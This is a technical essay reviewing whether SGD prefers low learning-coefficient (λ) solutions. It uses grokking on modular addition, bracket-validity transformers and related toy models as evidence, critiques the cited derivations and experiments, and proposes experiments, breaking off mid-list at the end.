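In modular addition, the input is a pair of whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime, and the correct output is the remainder of a + b after division by p. For p = 53 there are 2,809 pairs. A network that trains on 40% of them, about 1,124 pairs, can either memorize each answer or learn a rule that also works for the other 1,685.

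A network's accuracy on the training pairs often reaches 100% early, while its accuracy on the held-out pairs stays low for a long time and then rises steeply. Power and colleagues reported this delay, known as grokking, in 2022.

The rule that networks learn usually involves waves. Let ω = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. Squaring cos ωa + cos ωb produces the term 2 cos ωa cos ωb, which equals cos ω(a + b) + cos ω(a − b). The term cos ω(a + b) depends only on the sum a + b, and adding p to the sum leaves it unchanged. Other neurons cancel the unwanted terms, and several frequencies together single out the right answer. This algorithm has variants, all called Fourier solutions here.

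The three views of SGD explain the delay before generalisation differently. If SGD samples roughly as a posterior does, it should eventually leave the memorising solution whenever the generalising one has the same loss and a lower λ. If gradient noise moves training along connected minima, the move to the generalising solution should depend on that noise, and using the full dataset at every step should prevent it. If the outcome depends on initialization and optimizer settings, they should control whether and when a run generalises, and any fall in λ would be a by-product. All three views predict that λ̂ falls during grokking if the generalising solution has the lower λ, so observing the fall doesn't show which view is correct.

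### The first measurements

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), a hackathon project, estimated λ for this task. For networks that generalised, λ̂ grew almost exactly in proportion to the modulus p. It was about 8p, twice the value expected for a single circuit (a group of neurons that does the addition with one frequency). The number of circuits made little difference. At p = 53, networks with four to seven circuits had estimates within about 10% of each other.

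To study memorisation, they replaced addition with a random table, which has no rule to learn. For tables of p numbers, with p up to 25, λ̂ was close to the number of training examples, 0.8p², plus a constant. Without the constant, that is 500 at p = 25, compared with 200 for a network that has learned addition.

This supports the premise that memorising requires a higher λ than generalising. It doesn't show that SGD prefers solutions with a lower λ, because the two networks were fitted to different data and were never alternatives in the same training run.

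Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated λ at points along the training path and found that the estimates correlated closely with the test loss, although they use only training data. A reader of the post was unconvinced because λ̂ was rising more steeply where the test loss began to fall, and suggested that the falling training loss could explain this. The objection is hard to dismiss, since the estimator assumes the network is at a minimum, which isn't true in the middle of training.

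### λ̂ over 100 training runs

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) report the fullest measurements in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Their network has one hidden layer of K neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of its inputs. The input is two lists of p numbers, with a single 1 in the first list to mark a and a single 1 in the second to mark b. The network has p outputs and is trained on squared error. In the main experiment, p was 53, K was 1,024, and the network trained on 40% of the pairs. The learning rate was 0.0001, the weight decay was 0.00001, and the batch size was 128. They averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

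Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. While it stayed there, λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell, and validation accuracy (accuracy on the held-out pairs) rose sharply. The curves were similar for other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. The paper describes the fall as consistent with SGD preferring regions of lower λ, and states that it doesn't analyse the dynamics of SGD directly.

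However, flat training accuracy does not mean equal loss. If it did, the first part of the curve would be evidence against a preference for lower coefficients, because λ̂ rises there.

Cullen and colleagues also estimated the trace of the Hessian, which is the total curvature of the loss. It followed λ̂ closely until the end of the grokking phase. After both accuracies levelled off, λ̂ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. They interpret this as weight decay still simplifying the network while the directions that remained in use became sharper.

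The sampler's settings suggest another reason why the two curves agree at first. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, the values in these experiments, a direction in which the loss has curvature h adds

½ · 30h/(30h + 5)

to λ̂. This is the full ½ only if h is well above 1/6. For much smaller h it is about 3h, so many weakly curved directions together contribute about three times their share of the trace. Reducing the curvature in those directions lowers λ̂ even if the exact λ stays the same. A sharp direction, by contrast, can add any amount to the trace but at most ½ to λ̂. The later divergence therefore fits a loss whose curvature is concentrating in fewer directions, as Cullen and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't establish that the exact λ fell.

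### Which solution has the lower λ?

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ at the two kinds of solution. For the memorising solution, they assume that the incoming weights of the hidden neurons are still random and that only the outgoing weights have learned. Then λ is at most pK/2. For the late, generalising solution they give

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

This formula comes from counting directions in weight space. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing weights down by the right amount doesn't change the network's output, which leaves 3p − 1 directions per neuron. The formula is "generic", meaning that it applies when there are no special relations among the neurons.

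Cullen and colleagues don't compare the two formulas at the size of their own network. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorising value is at most 27,136 and the generalising value is 80,896, which is the reverse of the order they claim. The memorising value equals its maximum because 1,024 random neurons give linearly independent outputs on 1,124 training pairs.

The formulas do allow a lower λ at the generalising solution. The paper remarks that K_eff replaces K if only K_eff of the neurons are distinct and non-zero. The generalising solution then has the lower λ if K_eff is below 53 × 1,024/158, or about 344, which is roughly a third of the neurons. This is possible because, as Levine notes, Fourier solutions can fit the whole table exactly with 2p − 1 neurons, or 105 here. With K_eff = 105, the formula gives λ = 8,295.

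The remark leaves out what the unused neurons add to λ. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero but its incoming weights are not, changing any of its 53 outgoing weights changes an output to first order, so the neuron can still raise λ. This first-order effect disappears only when the incoming weights are also zero, and then the solution set is not smooth, although the remark requires it to be.

The two formulas also aren't directly comparable, because one holds the incoming weights fixed and the other lets all the weights vary. A fairer comparison holds the incoming weights fixed in both cases. If every neuron in the generalising solution has a single frequency, each neuron's squared output is a combination of functions of a alone, functions of b alone, and four products of waves for that frequency. Over all frequencies that makes 4p − 3 = 209 independent functions, however many neurons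 there are. The generalising solution then has the lower λ, at most 53 × 209/2, or about 5,540, compared with 27,136 for random neurons.

More basically, the generic value of 80,896 can't be the λ of the training loss. The loss depends on 53 outputs for each of 1,124 training pairs, or 59,572 outputs in total. Where the exact fits form a smooth set and the loss curves upward in every direction that leaves it, λ is half the number of independent ways in which small weight changes affect those outputs, so it is at most 29,786. Training on all 2,809 pairs would raise that limit to 74,438.5, still below the generic value.

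The formula gives too high a value because it counts changes to the network that don't affect its output on any input. For example, it counts a term that matters only when a is both 3 and 5, which is impossible. The theorem behind the formula requires every change the formula counts to affect the loss, and modular addition doesn't satisfy this condition.

| Case (p = 53, K = 1,024) | Weights that vary | λ |
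|---|---|---|
| Memorising solution, random neurons | Outgoing only | 27,136 |
| Fourier solution, single-frequency neurons | Outgoing only | At most about 5,540 |
| Generic formula for the generalising solution | All | 80,896 |
| Limit at smooth exact fits, training pairs | All | 29,786 |
| Limit at smooth exact fits, all pairs | All | 74,438.5 |

When all the weights are free, a typical memorising fit probably has a λ at the limit of 29,786, because the network has almost three times as many weights as training outputs. Any smooth exact fit with fewer independent directions would then have a lower λ. The ordering that Cullen and colleagues claim is therefore plausible for the training loss, although their formulas don't prove it.

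Their experiments don't confirm the formula for the generalising solution either. The final λ̂ grew linearly with p and with K, as K(3p − 1)/2 does, but pK/2 is also linear in both. We can't use the size of λ̂ to choose between these formulas, because it varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings. The growth with K suggests that wide networks don't settle on a fixed small set of neurons. But Panickssery and Vaintrob found that λ̂ grew more slowly than network size, so it's still uncertain how K_eff depends on width.

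### Must the lowest λ be a Fourier solution?

Levine lists an open problem about the same kind of network, with all p² pairs as training data, p odd and at least 2p − 1 hidden neurons. He asks whether, within a ball of parameter settings that contains a Fourier solution, every exact fit with the lowest λ must consist of single-frequency neurons, apart from neurons that contribute nothing. The smallest case he proposes is p = 5 with nine neurons, which has only 135 weights and 125 outputs to fit. He suggests using the network's symmetries or computer algebra to classify the most degenerate fits.

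A proof would show that the lowest λ determines which algorithm the network uses, at least inside the ball. A single exact fit with an equally low λ but a different form would refute this. Neither result would explain grokking, which involves a choice between correct and incorrect solutions. The problem compares only networks that fit all p² pairs, so there are no unseen pairs to generalise to.

Even a proof that Fourier solutions have a low λ would not show that SGD finds them for that reason. Morwani and colleagues have already derived such solutions by maximising the margin instead. According to the summary in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026), when a wide network with squared activations classifies the full table with the largest possible margin for its weight norm, each neuron has a single frequency and the neurons together use every frequency. If small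 weights and a low λ lead to the same solutions, finding SGD at one of them can't show which of the two mattered.

### Does the drop in free energy predict the delay?

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the free energy predicts how long grokking takes. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the waiting time for a reaction grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier. The hypothesis is that

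time to generalise ∝ exp(β_eff · ΔF)

where ΔF is the free energy of the memorising network minus that of the generalising one, and β_eff is a constant that depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

Lakkapragada trained 500 networks with p = 53 on 40% of the pairs and analyzed only the 168 that grokked. A line fitted to the logarithm of the delay against ΔF had a negative slope, which Lakkapragada considers consistent with the hypothesis. Lakkapragada also describes the R² as low, which means that ΔF accounts for little of the variation in the delay.

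The sign of the slope is hard to interpret. Lakkapragada states that ΔF is negative, but under the definition above, ΔF is positive when free energy falls. If β_eff is also positive, larger falls should take longer, so the slope should be positive.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that the waiting time in the Arrhenius law depends on the barrier between two states, while ΔF is the difference between the states themselves. Two pairs of basins can have the same ΔF and very different barriers. Lakkapragada didn't measure the barrier and leaves this to future work. Leaving out the other 332 runs may also distort the fit, because it excludes any run that would have generalised after training ended, and those runs would have had the longest delays.

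The same test on 60 small networks, like those Chen and colleagues studied, gave a line with a positive slope. The slope was negative with a different method of detecting the transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive. Neither experiment is useful evidence that λ controls the timing.

A footnote in the same paper describes a sine-wave fitting task where a wide network that memorised the data had a lower λ̂ than a linear model built from waves. These are different models, so their solutions are not two minima of one loss. But the example shows that one can't infer a high λ from memorisation.

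### Weight decay breaks the tie

Most grokking experiments use weight decay, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights. Two solutions with the same training loss can therefore differ in the objective that the optimizer reduces. If the generalising solution has smaller weights, training can move toward it by lowering this objective, even if SGD has no preference for low λ.

In the network that Cullen and colleagues used, the weight decay penalty could also have lowered λ as a side effect of reducing the weights. Let s be the strength of a neuron's contribution, defined as the size of its outgoing weights times the squared size of its incoming weights. The smallest penalty for a given s is proportional to s^(2/3), so dividing the same strength equally among eight neurons doubles the total penalty (8 × (1/8)^(2/3) = 2). Weight decay therefore favors solutions that concentrate their strength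 in few neurons, and these tend to have a lower λ.

Some accounts of grokking rely entirely on this kind of pressure. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes one by Musat, in which weight decay reduces the weight norm along the set of zero-loss solutions until the network generalises. It also reports a finding by Manir and Rupa that whether a network groks depends more on regularisation and optimisation than on architecture.

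Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose a more detailed mechanism, in which weight decay drives feature learning by preventing the network from fitting the data exactly. They study networks trained on squared error whose output is multiplied by c^D when all the weights are multiplied by c. Let Λ measure how strongly small weight changes can move the outputs in some direction, and let μ be the suitably normalised strength of weight decay. If Λ stays fixed, the fraction of the target that remains unlearned in that direction is

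Dμ/(Λ + Dμ)

When Λ is 99 times Dμ, 1% remains unlearned, and when the two are equal, half does. The remaining error is largest where the current features are weakest. In the theory, this error strengthens the features the task needs until the network classifies held-out pairs correctly. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this strengthening effect and that it doesn't follow from the symmetry of the task.

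These explanations are less certain for the main experiment of Cullen and colleagues, because its weight decay may have had little effect. In plain SGD and in AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − (learning rate × weight decay) at every step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.00001, each step shrinks the weights by one part in a billion. Their baseline of 100,000 passes through the data takes about 900,000 steps, which would shrink the weights by less than 0.1% in total. If they used Adam with the weight decay term added to the gradient, the effect could be much larger, because Adam enlarges small gradients.

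So under plain SGD or AdamW, weight decay would be far too weak to cause the grokking they observed, or the later fall in λ̂ that they attribute to weight decay. That would rule out one rival explanation, but it wouldn't establish a preference for low λ, since the remaining training loss could still drive the change.

### Larger learning rates and shorter delays

Cullen and colleagues measured the severity of grokking as the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over the whole run. They set severity to zero for runs whose final validation accuracy was below 95%. Severity fell markedly as the learning rate rose, and the peak in λ̂ was also lower at larger learning rates. They suggest that a larger learning rate steers training away from sharp regions with high λ, but they present this as an interpretation and do not derive it.

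A larger learning rate also speeds up ordinary training and strengthens the weight decay applied at each step. In the theory of Pracher and colleagues, the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), so doubling the learning rate at a fixed weight decay halves the delay. They trained one network at each point of an 84-by-90 grid of settings and found this relationship where weight decay was weak. It also held for a small transformer. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) also finds that raising either the learning rate or the weight decay while holding the other fixed makes grokking faster. It adds that standard implementations of AdamW multiply the two, so changing the learning rate also changes the strength of weight decay.

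This relationship between learning rate and delay doesn't depend on λ. Pracher and colleagues point out that others have derived the same time scale for linear models trained with weight decay. The minima of these models all have the same λ, so a preference for low λ can't cause the delay there.

The lower peak in λ̂ may have a similar explanation. If useful features begin to form before memorisation is complete, the network never reaches a fully memorising solution, and λ̂ peaks at a lower value. A larger learning rate could increase this overlap even if λ has no influence on the training path. To separate these possibilities, one could vary the learning rate while holding its product with weight decay fixed, and compare the networks at equal training loss instead of after equal numbers of steps.

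### Large starting weights and lazy training

Larger starting weights also lengthen the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark traced grokking to large initial weights. The network fits its training data quickly while the weights are still large, and weight decay then slowly shrinks them until the network generalises. Lyu and colleagues proved a version of this for starting weights of scale α and a small weight decay, in which the change comes after a time of order (log α)/(weight decay). The logarithm would be expected if the weights shrink exponentially. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) finds that the delay grows nearly linearly with the scale of the starting weights, so the exact dependence may differ between set-ups.

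Tanishq Kumar and colleagues describe grokking as a transition from lazy training to feature learning. They controlled how lazy training was by multiplying the network's output by a factor. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* shows that the effect of this factor depends on the optimizer. A larger factor slowed grokking when the learning rate was scaled down as the factor grew, but a smaller factor slowed it when the learning rate was fixed.

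These results favour the view that initialization and optimizer settings determine which solution training reaches, at least over the length of an ordinary run. Without weight decay in the objective, changing the starting weights doesn't change the set of minima or the value of λ at any of them. So if changing only the starting weights determines whether a network has generalised by the end of training, a difference in λ between the solutions can't be the whole explanation.

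### Grokking without weight decay or noise

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show that grokking can occur without weight decay. Each example in their model has a label y of +1 or −1, one useful input εy, and d inputs of pure noise. The network computes

f = uv · εy + w·z

where z is the vector of noise inputs and u, v and w are the parameters. If ε is small, the network quickly learns to fit the training labels with the noise inputs. The useful part grows slowly, because its gradient is small, and takes a time of order 1/ε to develop.

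With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, the network cannot fit the training data exactly from the noise alone. The best fit to the noise leaves about 10% of the squared error, though it may already classify every training example correctly. Gradient descent then removes the remaining error by learning the useful input. So generalisation is delayed, but it happens while the training loss is still falling, not through selection between minima of equal loss.

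With more noise inputs than examples, the model can use the noise to fit the labels exactly, so the memorising and generalising solutions have equal loss. Gning and Dohmatob find that training then stays at the memorising solution, with a test accuracy of 50%. λ wouldn't favor the generalising solution either. Fitting n examples exactly puts n independent conditions on w, so λ is n/2 at both solutions and everywhere between them. This model is much simpler than a network that learns modular addition, but it shows that a solution that generalises better needn't have a lower λ.

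Gradient noise isn't necessary for grokking either. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained networks on modular addition with p = 31, using every training pair at each step, so there was no batch noise. In all 20 runs, training accuracy stayed at 100% between steps 4,500 and 12,000 and training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to at least 90%. They did use weight decay and an unusual optimizer that takes steps of fixed length even when the gradient is small, so ordinary SGD might have stopped moving on such a plateau. They also didn't measure λ̂, and losses that differ by several percent may not be close enough to equal for comparing λ.

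### A test with equal losses

The evidence so far shows that λ̂ can fall while a network groks. To show that SGD prefers the lower λ, an experiment would have to remove the other reasons the weights might move. It could train networks without weight decay and collect memorising and generalising solutions for the same training pairs, all with a training loss very close to zero. With a small prime, λ could be calculated without the sampler. For p = 11, 40% of the pairs gives about 48 examples and 528 outputs, few enough to calculate how many independent changes to the outputs the weights can produce. λ is exactly half that number wherever the weights that fit the training data exactly form a smooth set.

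Because SGD stops moving once it fits the training data exactly, the experimenter would then add label noise, start equal numbers of runs at each kind of solution, and count how many runs move from each kind to the other. The control runs would have no label noise and use all the training pairs at every step.

Even if training clearly moves toward the generalising solutions, the cause might be curvature rather than λ, because label noise drives training toward a smaller Hessian trace. Late in the runs of Cullen and colleagues, however, λ̂ fell while the trace rose. If this also happened without weight decay and at constant training loss, neither weight decay nor a drift toward lower curvature could explain the fall in λ̂.

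## Tasks with two known solutions: which one do training runs reach?

In grokking experiments, weight decay or remaining training loss usually pushes the optimizer away from the memorising solution, whatever its λ. Tasks that two known rules solve perfectly are a more direct test. Both rules fit every training example but give different answers on other inputs, so a network's answers there show which rule it has learned. An experimenter can then estimate λ for both rules and count how many runs reach the one with the lower λ.

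### Counting brackets or checking how they nest

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is valid. (A transformer is a network that uses attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence.) Two rules fit the training data:

- Equal count: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
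- Nested: the counts are equal and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

The string "(()())" passes both the equal-count and nesting tests, "((()" fails both, and ")(" passes only the equal-count test. Half of the 200,000 training strings pass both tests and half fail both. Li and colleagues then tested each network on 1,000 strings that, like ")(", pass only the equal-count test. A network's nested score is the share of these strings it rejects, so a network that follows only the equal-count rule scores 0 and one that follows only the nesting rule scores 1.

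The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three weight decay settings, including zero. Each combination had 15 runs, one for each pairing of five weight initializations with three data orders. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the same distribution as the training data.

| Layers | Networks | Nested score of exactly 0 | Nested score of 0.9 or more |
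|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

The scores form loose clusters. About two thirds of the networks fall between the last two columns, and only three reject every ambiguous string. Twelve one-layer networks follow a third rule on the ambiguous strings, accepting those that begin with an opening bracket, although this rule would fail on the training data.

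Depth had the largest effect. Most two-layer networks tended toward nesting, and only 2% scored below 0.2. Scores for three-layer networks varied widely, and the largest group (20 networks) scored below 0.1. Weight decay shifted one-layer and three-layer networks toward equal count but two-layer networks toward nesting. The number of heads had no significant effect. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could move the score by more than 0.9.

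λ depends on the architecture, so the effect of depth could reflect a difference in λ, which Li and colleagues did not measure. The effect of the starting weights and data order could not, because neither changes λ at a given solution. With 200,000 examples, an advantage of 1 in λ gives posterior odds of 200,000 to one, leaving constants aside. Settings in which both rules turn up often are therefore hard to reconcile with the scaling claim, unless the two values of λ nearly tie or the losses differ.

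The losses may well differ. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, so a network with 99% accuracy has an average loss of at least 0.0069. At this dataset size, a difference of 5 in λ is equivalent to a loss difference of only 0.0003 nats per example. Even two networks with perfect accuracy can differ by more than that. Cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so without weight decay there is no exact minimum at finite weights, and each run stops at some loss above zero.

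Networks that learn the equal-count rule often do so at about the time they fit the training data, while those that learn the nesting rule often do so long afterwards. A slow move toward lower λ could cause this delay if nesting has the lower λ, but so could weight decay or the remaining loss.

### Changing λ by changing the data

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet tried to control which rule networks learn. They reasoned that if SGD favours solutions with lower λ, adding training examples that raise λ for one rule should make networks learn the other. The added examples must fit both rules so that neither has an advantage in accuracy.

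To find such examples, they sampled weights around trained networks and measured how the loss on each string varied together with the total loss. From this they calculated a susceptibility, which estimates how giving the string more weight would change λ̂. They did this for 1,024 strings and 30 of the networks from the earlier study, then compared the three networks with the highest nested scores (about 0.91) with the three lowest (0.111 or less). Two kinds of invalid string stood out:

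- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The calculation predicted that they would raise λ̂ for the nested rule.
- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets are ahead at least as often as opening ones along the way. These were supposed to raise λ̂ for equal count.

Wang and Murfet generated many strings of each kind and made two new datasets by replacing ordinary invalid examples with these strings. They measured λ̂ for 15 of the existing three-layer networks on all three datasets. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders.

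| Training data | λ̂ of equal-count networks | λ̂ of nested networks | Mean nested score of new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | Hardly changed | Rose substantially | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | Fell | Fell much more | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with almost nested strings learned equal count, as predicted. The other dataset lowered λ̂ for both rules, which was not the intended effect. But λ̂ fell further for nesting, and more of the new networks learned nesting. In both cases, more runs learned the rule whose λ̂ had fallen relative to the other's.

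This is better evidence than a correlation because Wang and Murfet changed the data and predicted the direction of the first result. The size of the second shift is less certain. If we count a nested network as 0.9 and an equal-count network as 0, the mean scores correspond to about 34 nested networks in 100 on the original data and 55 in 100 with the almost equal strings. That difference would be about three standard errors if the runs were independent, but they shared ten sets of starting weights.

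Wang and Murfet suggest that λ̂ fell for both rules because the changes they made to the data were too large for a calculation that assumes tiny ones. The changes were large. About 3.7% of random strings are almost equal, but after the change such strings made up about 70% of the invalid examples.

The calculation has another problem, which would matter even for tiny changes. The susceptibility measures how the average of the original loss shifts as the posterior changes, whereas λ̂ on the new data uses the new loss. For example, if added data doubles the one-parameter loss w² to 2w², the average rise in the original loss halves. This looks like a fall in λ̂, but λ is 1/2 before and after.

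A third possibility is that the old networks were no longer at a minimum once the data changed, which can lower λ̂ without any change in degeneracy. Measuring λ̂ for networks trained on the new data would avoid this problem.

### Does the more common rule have the lower λ?

On the original data, most of the new networks learned equal count. If SGD prefers lower λ, equal count should have the lower λ there. Wang and Murfet discuss only how λ̂ changes from one dataset to another, not which rule has the lower value on the original data, so the preference claim is still untested. Equal count could have the higher λ and be learned in most runs because more starting points lead to it, and the added strings could shift the proportions even then.

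The proportions can be used to check the scaling claim. A split of 66 to 34 gives odds of about two to one, which for a posterior with 200,000 examples and equal constants implies a difference in λ of only about 0.05. If the exact values of λ differ by 1 or more, these runs can support a preference for lower λ, but not one as strong as the posterior's, unless very unequal constants or losses make up the difference.

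λ̂ may also be a poor estimate of λ in this experiment. Wang and Murfet set nβ to 100 and the localization strength γ to 500, 50 times the maximum that Lau and colleagues recommend. With these settings, as in the grokking experiments, λ̂ partly measures curvature, here in every direction where the curvature is well below 5. Almost nested strings could therefore raise λ̂ at nested networks by making the loss around those networks steeper, without changing the exact λ. The retraining results would then show that SGD avoids sharper solutions, which many researchers already accept, and would provide little evidence about degeneracy.

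### Could the added strings teach the rule directly?

The added examples may also have had their effect by changing the gradients early in training, with λ playing no role. The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Equal count requires only that the final depth be zero, while nesting also requires that the depth never go below zero.

In an almost nested string, the depth stays at zero or above until the last two brackets take it to −2, so checking for negative depth helps a network little more than checking the final count. Training on many such strings rewards accurate counting from the first steps.

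Almost equal strings have the opposite effect. Their final count is off by only two, but their depth is below zero for much of the string. A network that detects negative depth can reject them easily, so the gradients push it toward the feature that the nested rule needs.

This explanation predicts both results, including the second, where the forecast for λ̂ was wrong. It is also consistent with equal count appearing early in many runs. It is speculative because Wang and Murfet didn't track which features formed first, but nothing in their experiment rules it out.

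The second dataset may also have had a simpler bias. Wang and Murfet report removing 67,100 invalid strings and adding four copies each of 19,000 new ones. If those numbers are right, the dataset had about 8,900 more invalid strings than valid ones, which would slightly bias networks toward rejecting strings they classify with low confidence, including the ambiguous strings.

Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and they present their results as further evidence for it. The results support the claim that susceptibilities can identify data that changes which rule a network learns. They are weaker evidence for the link itself, because an example that is hard for a rule can affect both λ̂ and the early gradients.

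Switching the data partway through training could separate the two explanations. One group of networks would train on the modified data and then the original data, and another group would train in the reverse order. The final λ of each rule depends only on the data in use at the end. If a network's rule still follows the early data after long training on the later data, the final λ can't be what decides which rule it learns.

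### When lower loss competes with lower λ

Two other well-studied tasks have known solutions with different losses. These tasks can show whether training trades loss against λ as the posterior does, but not which solution SGD prefers when the losses are equal.

In the toy model of superposition, the hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon but a higher λ. Besides sampling the posterior, Chen and colleagues ran SGD on 1,000 training examples. They started some runs near a square arrangement of four weight vectors and another 400 at samples from the posterior given 100 examples. The loss fell in steps and plateaued at the losses of arrangements they had already identified. As the loss fell, the runs generally moved toward higher estimated λ.

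Chen and colleagues call a move from one arrangement to another during training a dynamical transition. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior mass moves between arrangements as the number of examples n grows. They hypothesize that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two arrangements. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the dynamical transitions they saw, and was inconclusive for those two. Not every Bayesian transition has a matching dynamical one, since the posterior switched from the pentagon to the hexagon but SGD never did.

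Some runs left the pentagon not for the hexagon but for a variant of the pentagon in which the bias of the unused sixth vector is positive. The variant and the hexagon both have λ = 8.5, but the hexagon has a lower loss (0.0482, against 0.0618 for the variant), so the posterior favours the hexagon, ignoring constants. SGD probably moved to the variant because it differs from the pentagon in only one bias, while reaching the hexagon requires rearranging all the vectors.

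Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a trade-off in a larger network, with 2.65 million parameters. Each input is a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y), where y is the inner product of x with a hidden vector t, plus noise. The network has to predict each y from the pairs before it. In training, t always comes from a fixed list of M vectors. Two methods work well:

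- The memorising method stores the M vectors and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs seen so far.
- Ridge regression estimates t from the pairs alone, with a penalty on large values, and works equally well for vectors outside the list.

The memorising method has a lower loss than ridge regression for every finite M, but its advantage shrinks as M grows. Its λ̂ was lower than ridge regression's for small M and higher for larger M.

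Networks trained with M up to 128 ended close to the memorising method, and those with M of 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. For M between 16 and 128, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Carroll and colleagues explain this by analogy with the posterior, which switches from the simpler solution to the more accurate one when

n/log n > (difference in λ)/(difference in loss)

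For example, if λ differs by 50 and the loss by 0.001, the switch comes at about 670,000 examples, or at about 1.4 million if the loss differs by only 0.0005. In the analogy, training time replaces n, so networks should stay near ridge regression longer as M grows.

The analogy predicts the order of events well but fails for large M. The posterior always switches to the memorising method eventually, but the networks with M of 362 or more never switched from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues list four possible reasons without choosing among them: limited capacity, too little training, loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between SGD and the posterior.

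The runs with these large values of M come closest to testing whether SGD prefers a lower learning coefficient, because the two solutions have nearly equal loss and the networks stay at ridge regression, which has the lower λ̂. However, the networks reach ridge regression first, so they could stay there even if SGD had no preference for it. Starting runs at the memorising solution with the same M would show whether SGD also moves toward ridge regression.

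The λ̂ comparison is also indirect, because the value for ridge regression comes from networks trained with many vectors, while the values for the memorising method come from networks trained with few. The memorising value stops rising above M = 32, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because the networks only partly implement the method.

### Different circuits for the same arithmetic

Modular addition offers a choice between two correct algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. Both algorithms place each number a on a circle at angle ωa, where ω is a multiple of 2π/59, and then score every possible answer c:

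- The Clock multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, as a clock hand does when it moves on by a number of hours. Its score for c is cos ω(a + b − c).
- The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. The line from the centre through the midpoint depends only on a + b, so it identifies the answer. The score is |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos ω(a + b − c).

The extra factor in the Pizza is close to zero when the two points lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then near the centre of the circle. A network can correct the resulting errors by using several circles with different values of ω. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles, a typical Pizza network answered 91.4% of pairs correctly and a typical Clock network answered 100% correctly.

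The standard transformer learned the Clock algorithm, and a version with constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm. Between these extremes, the algorithm learned changed sharply with attention strength and network width, and small changes to the starting weights could also change it. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once, and others learned neither algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues didn't compare the algorithms' λ, and their paper came out two months before Lau and colleagues' estimator. Apparently, nobody has yet determined which algorithm has the lower λ. Changing the attention changes the architecture and therefore each algorithm's λ, so a fair comparison needs a single architecture in which both algorithms appear.

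The Clock and the Pizza may not be separate solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In one Pizza network, for example, neurons that respond strongly to a number a also respond strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. Other groups of neurons have other spacings, and together the groups identify the answer. If a path of equal loss connects the Clock to the Pizza, SGD might drift between them, and we would be comparing two parts of one connected set.

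Networks also differ in which frequencies they use, but for addition modulo a prime, λ can't explain some of this variation. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor u preserves addition, since ua + ub = u(a + b). Relabelling a network's inputs and outputs in this way can turn any nonzero frequency into any other without changing λ or the loss on the full addition table. If two runs end at solutions that differ only by such a relabelling, the difference is due to chance.

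This tie need not hold for other groups. A group is a set with a multiplication rule, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and its irreducible representations are matrix-valued counterparts of the waves. For these reorderings, the matrices come in sizes 1, 4, 5 and 6. Relabelling can't turn a representation of size 4 into one of size 6, so solutions that use different sizes can differ in λ. Levine notes that networks trained on group multiplication use different representations from one random seed to the next. His open problem is to find how likely each set of representations is, given the width and the strength of weight decay. λ isn't part of the problem, but estimating it for each set would show whether the most common sets have the lowest values.

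### An experiment that could decide the question

The 270 bracket networks allow a first test that needs little compute, because Li and colleagues released their weights. With weight decay, two-layer networks tend to learn nesting and three-layer networks tend to learn equal count. If SGD prefers lower λ, nesting should have the lower λ̂ at two layers and equal count should have the lower λ̂ at three. No two-layer network learned pure equal count, so the experimenter would need to create some. One way is to train first with ambiguous strings labelled as valid, then continue on the original data.

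A full experiment would train new networks on the bracket task with the following controls:

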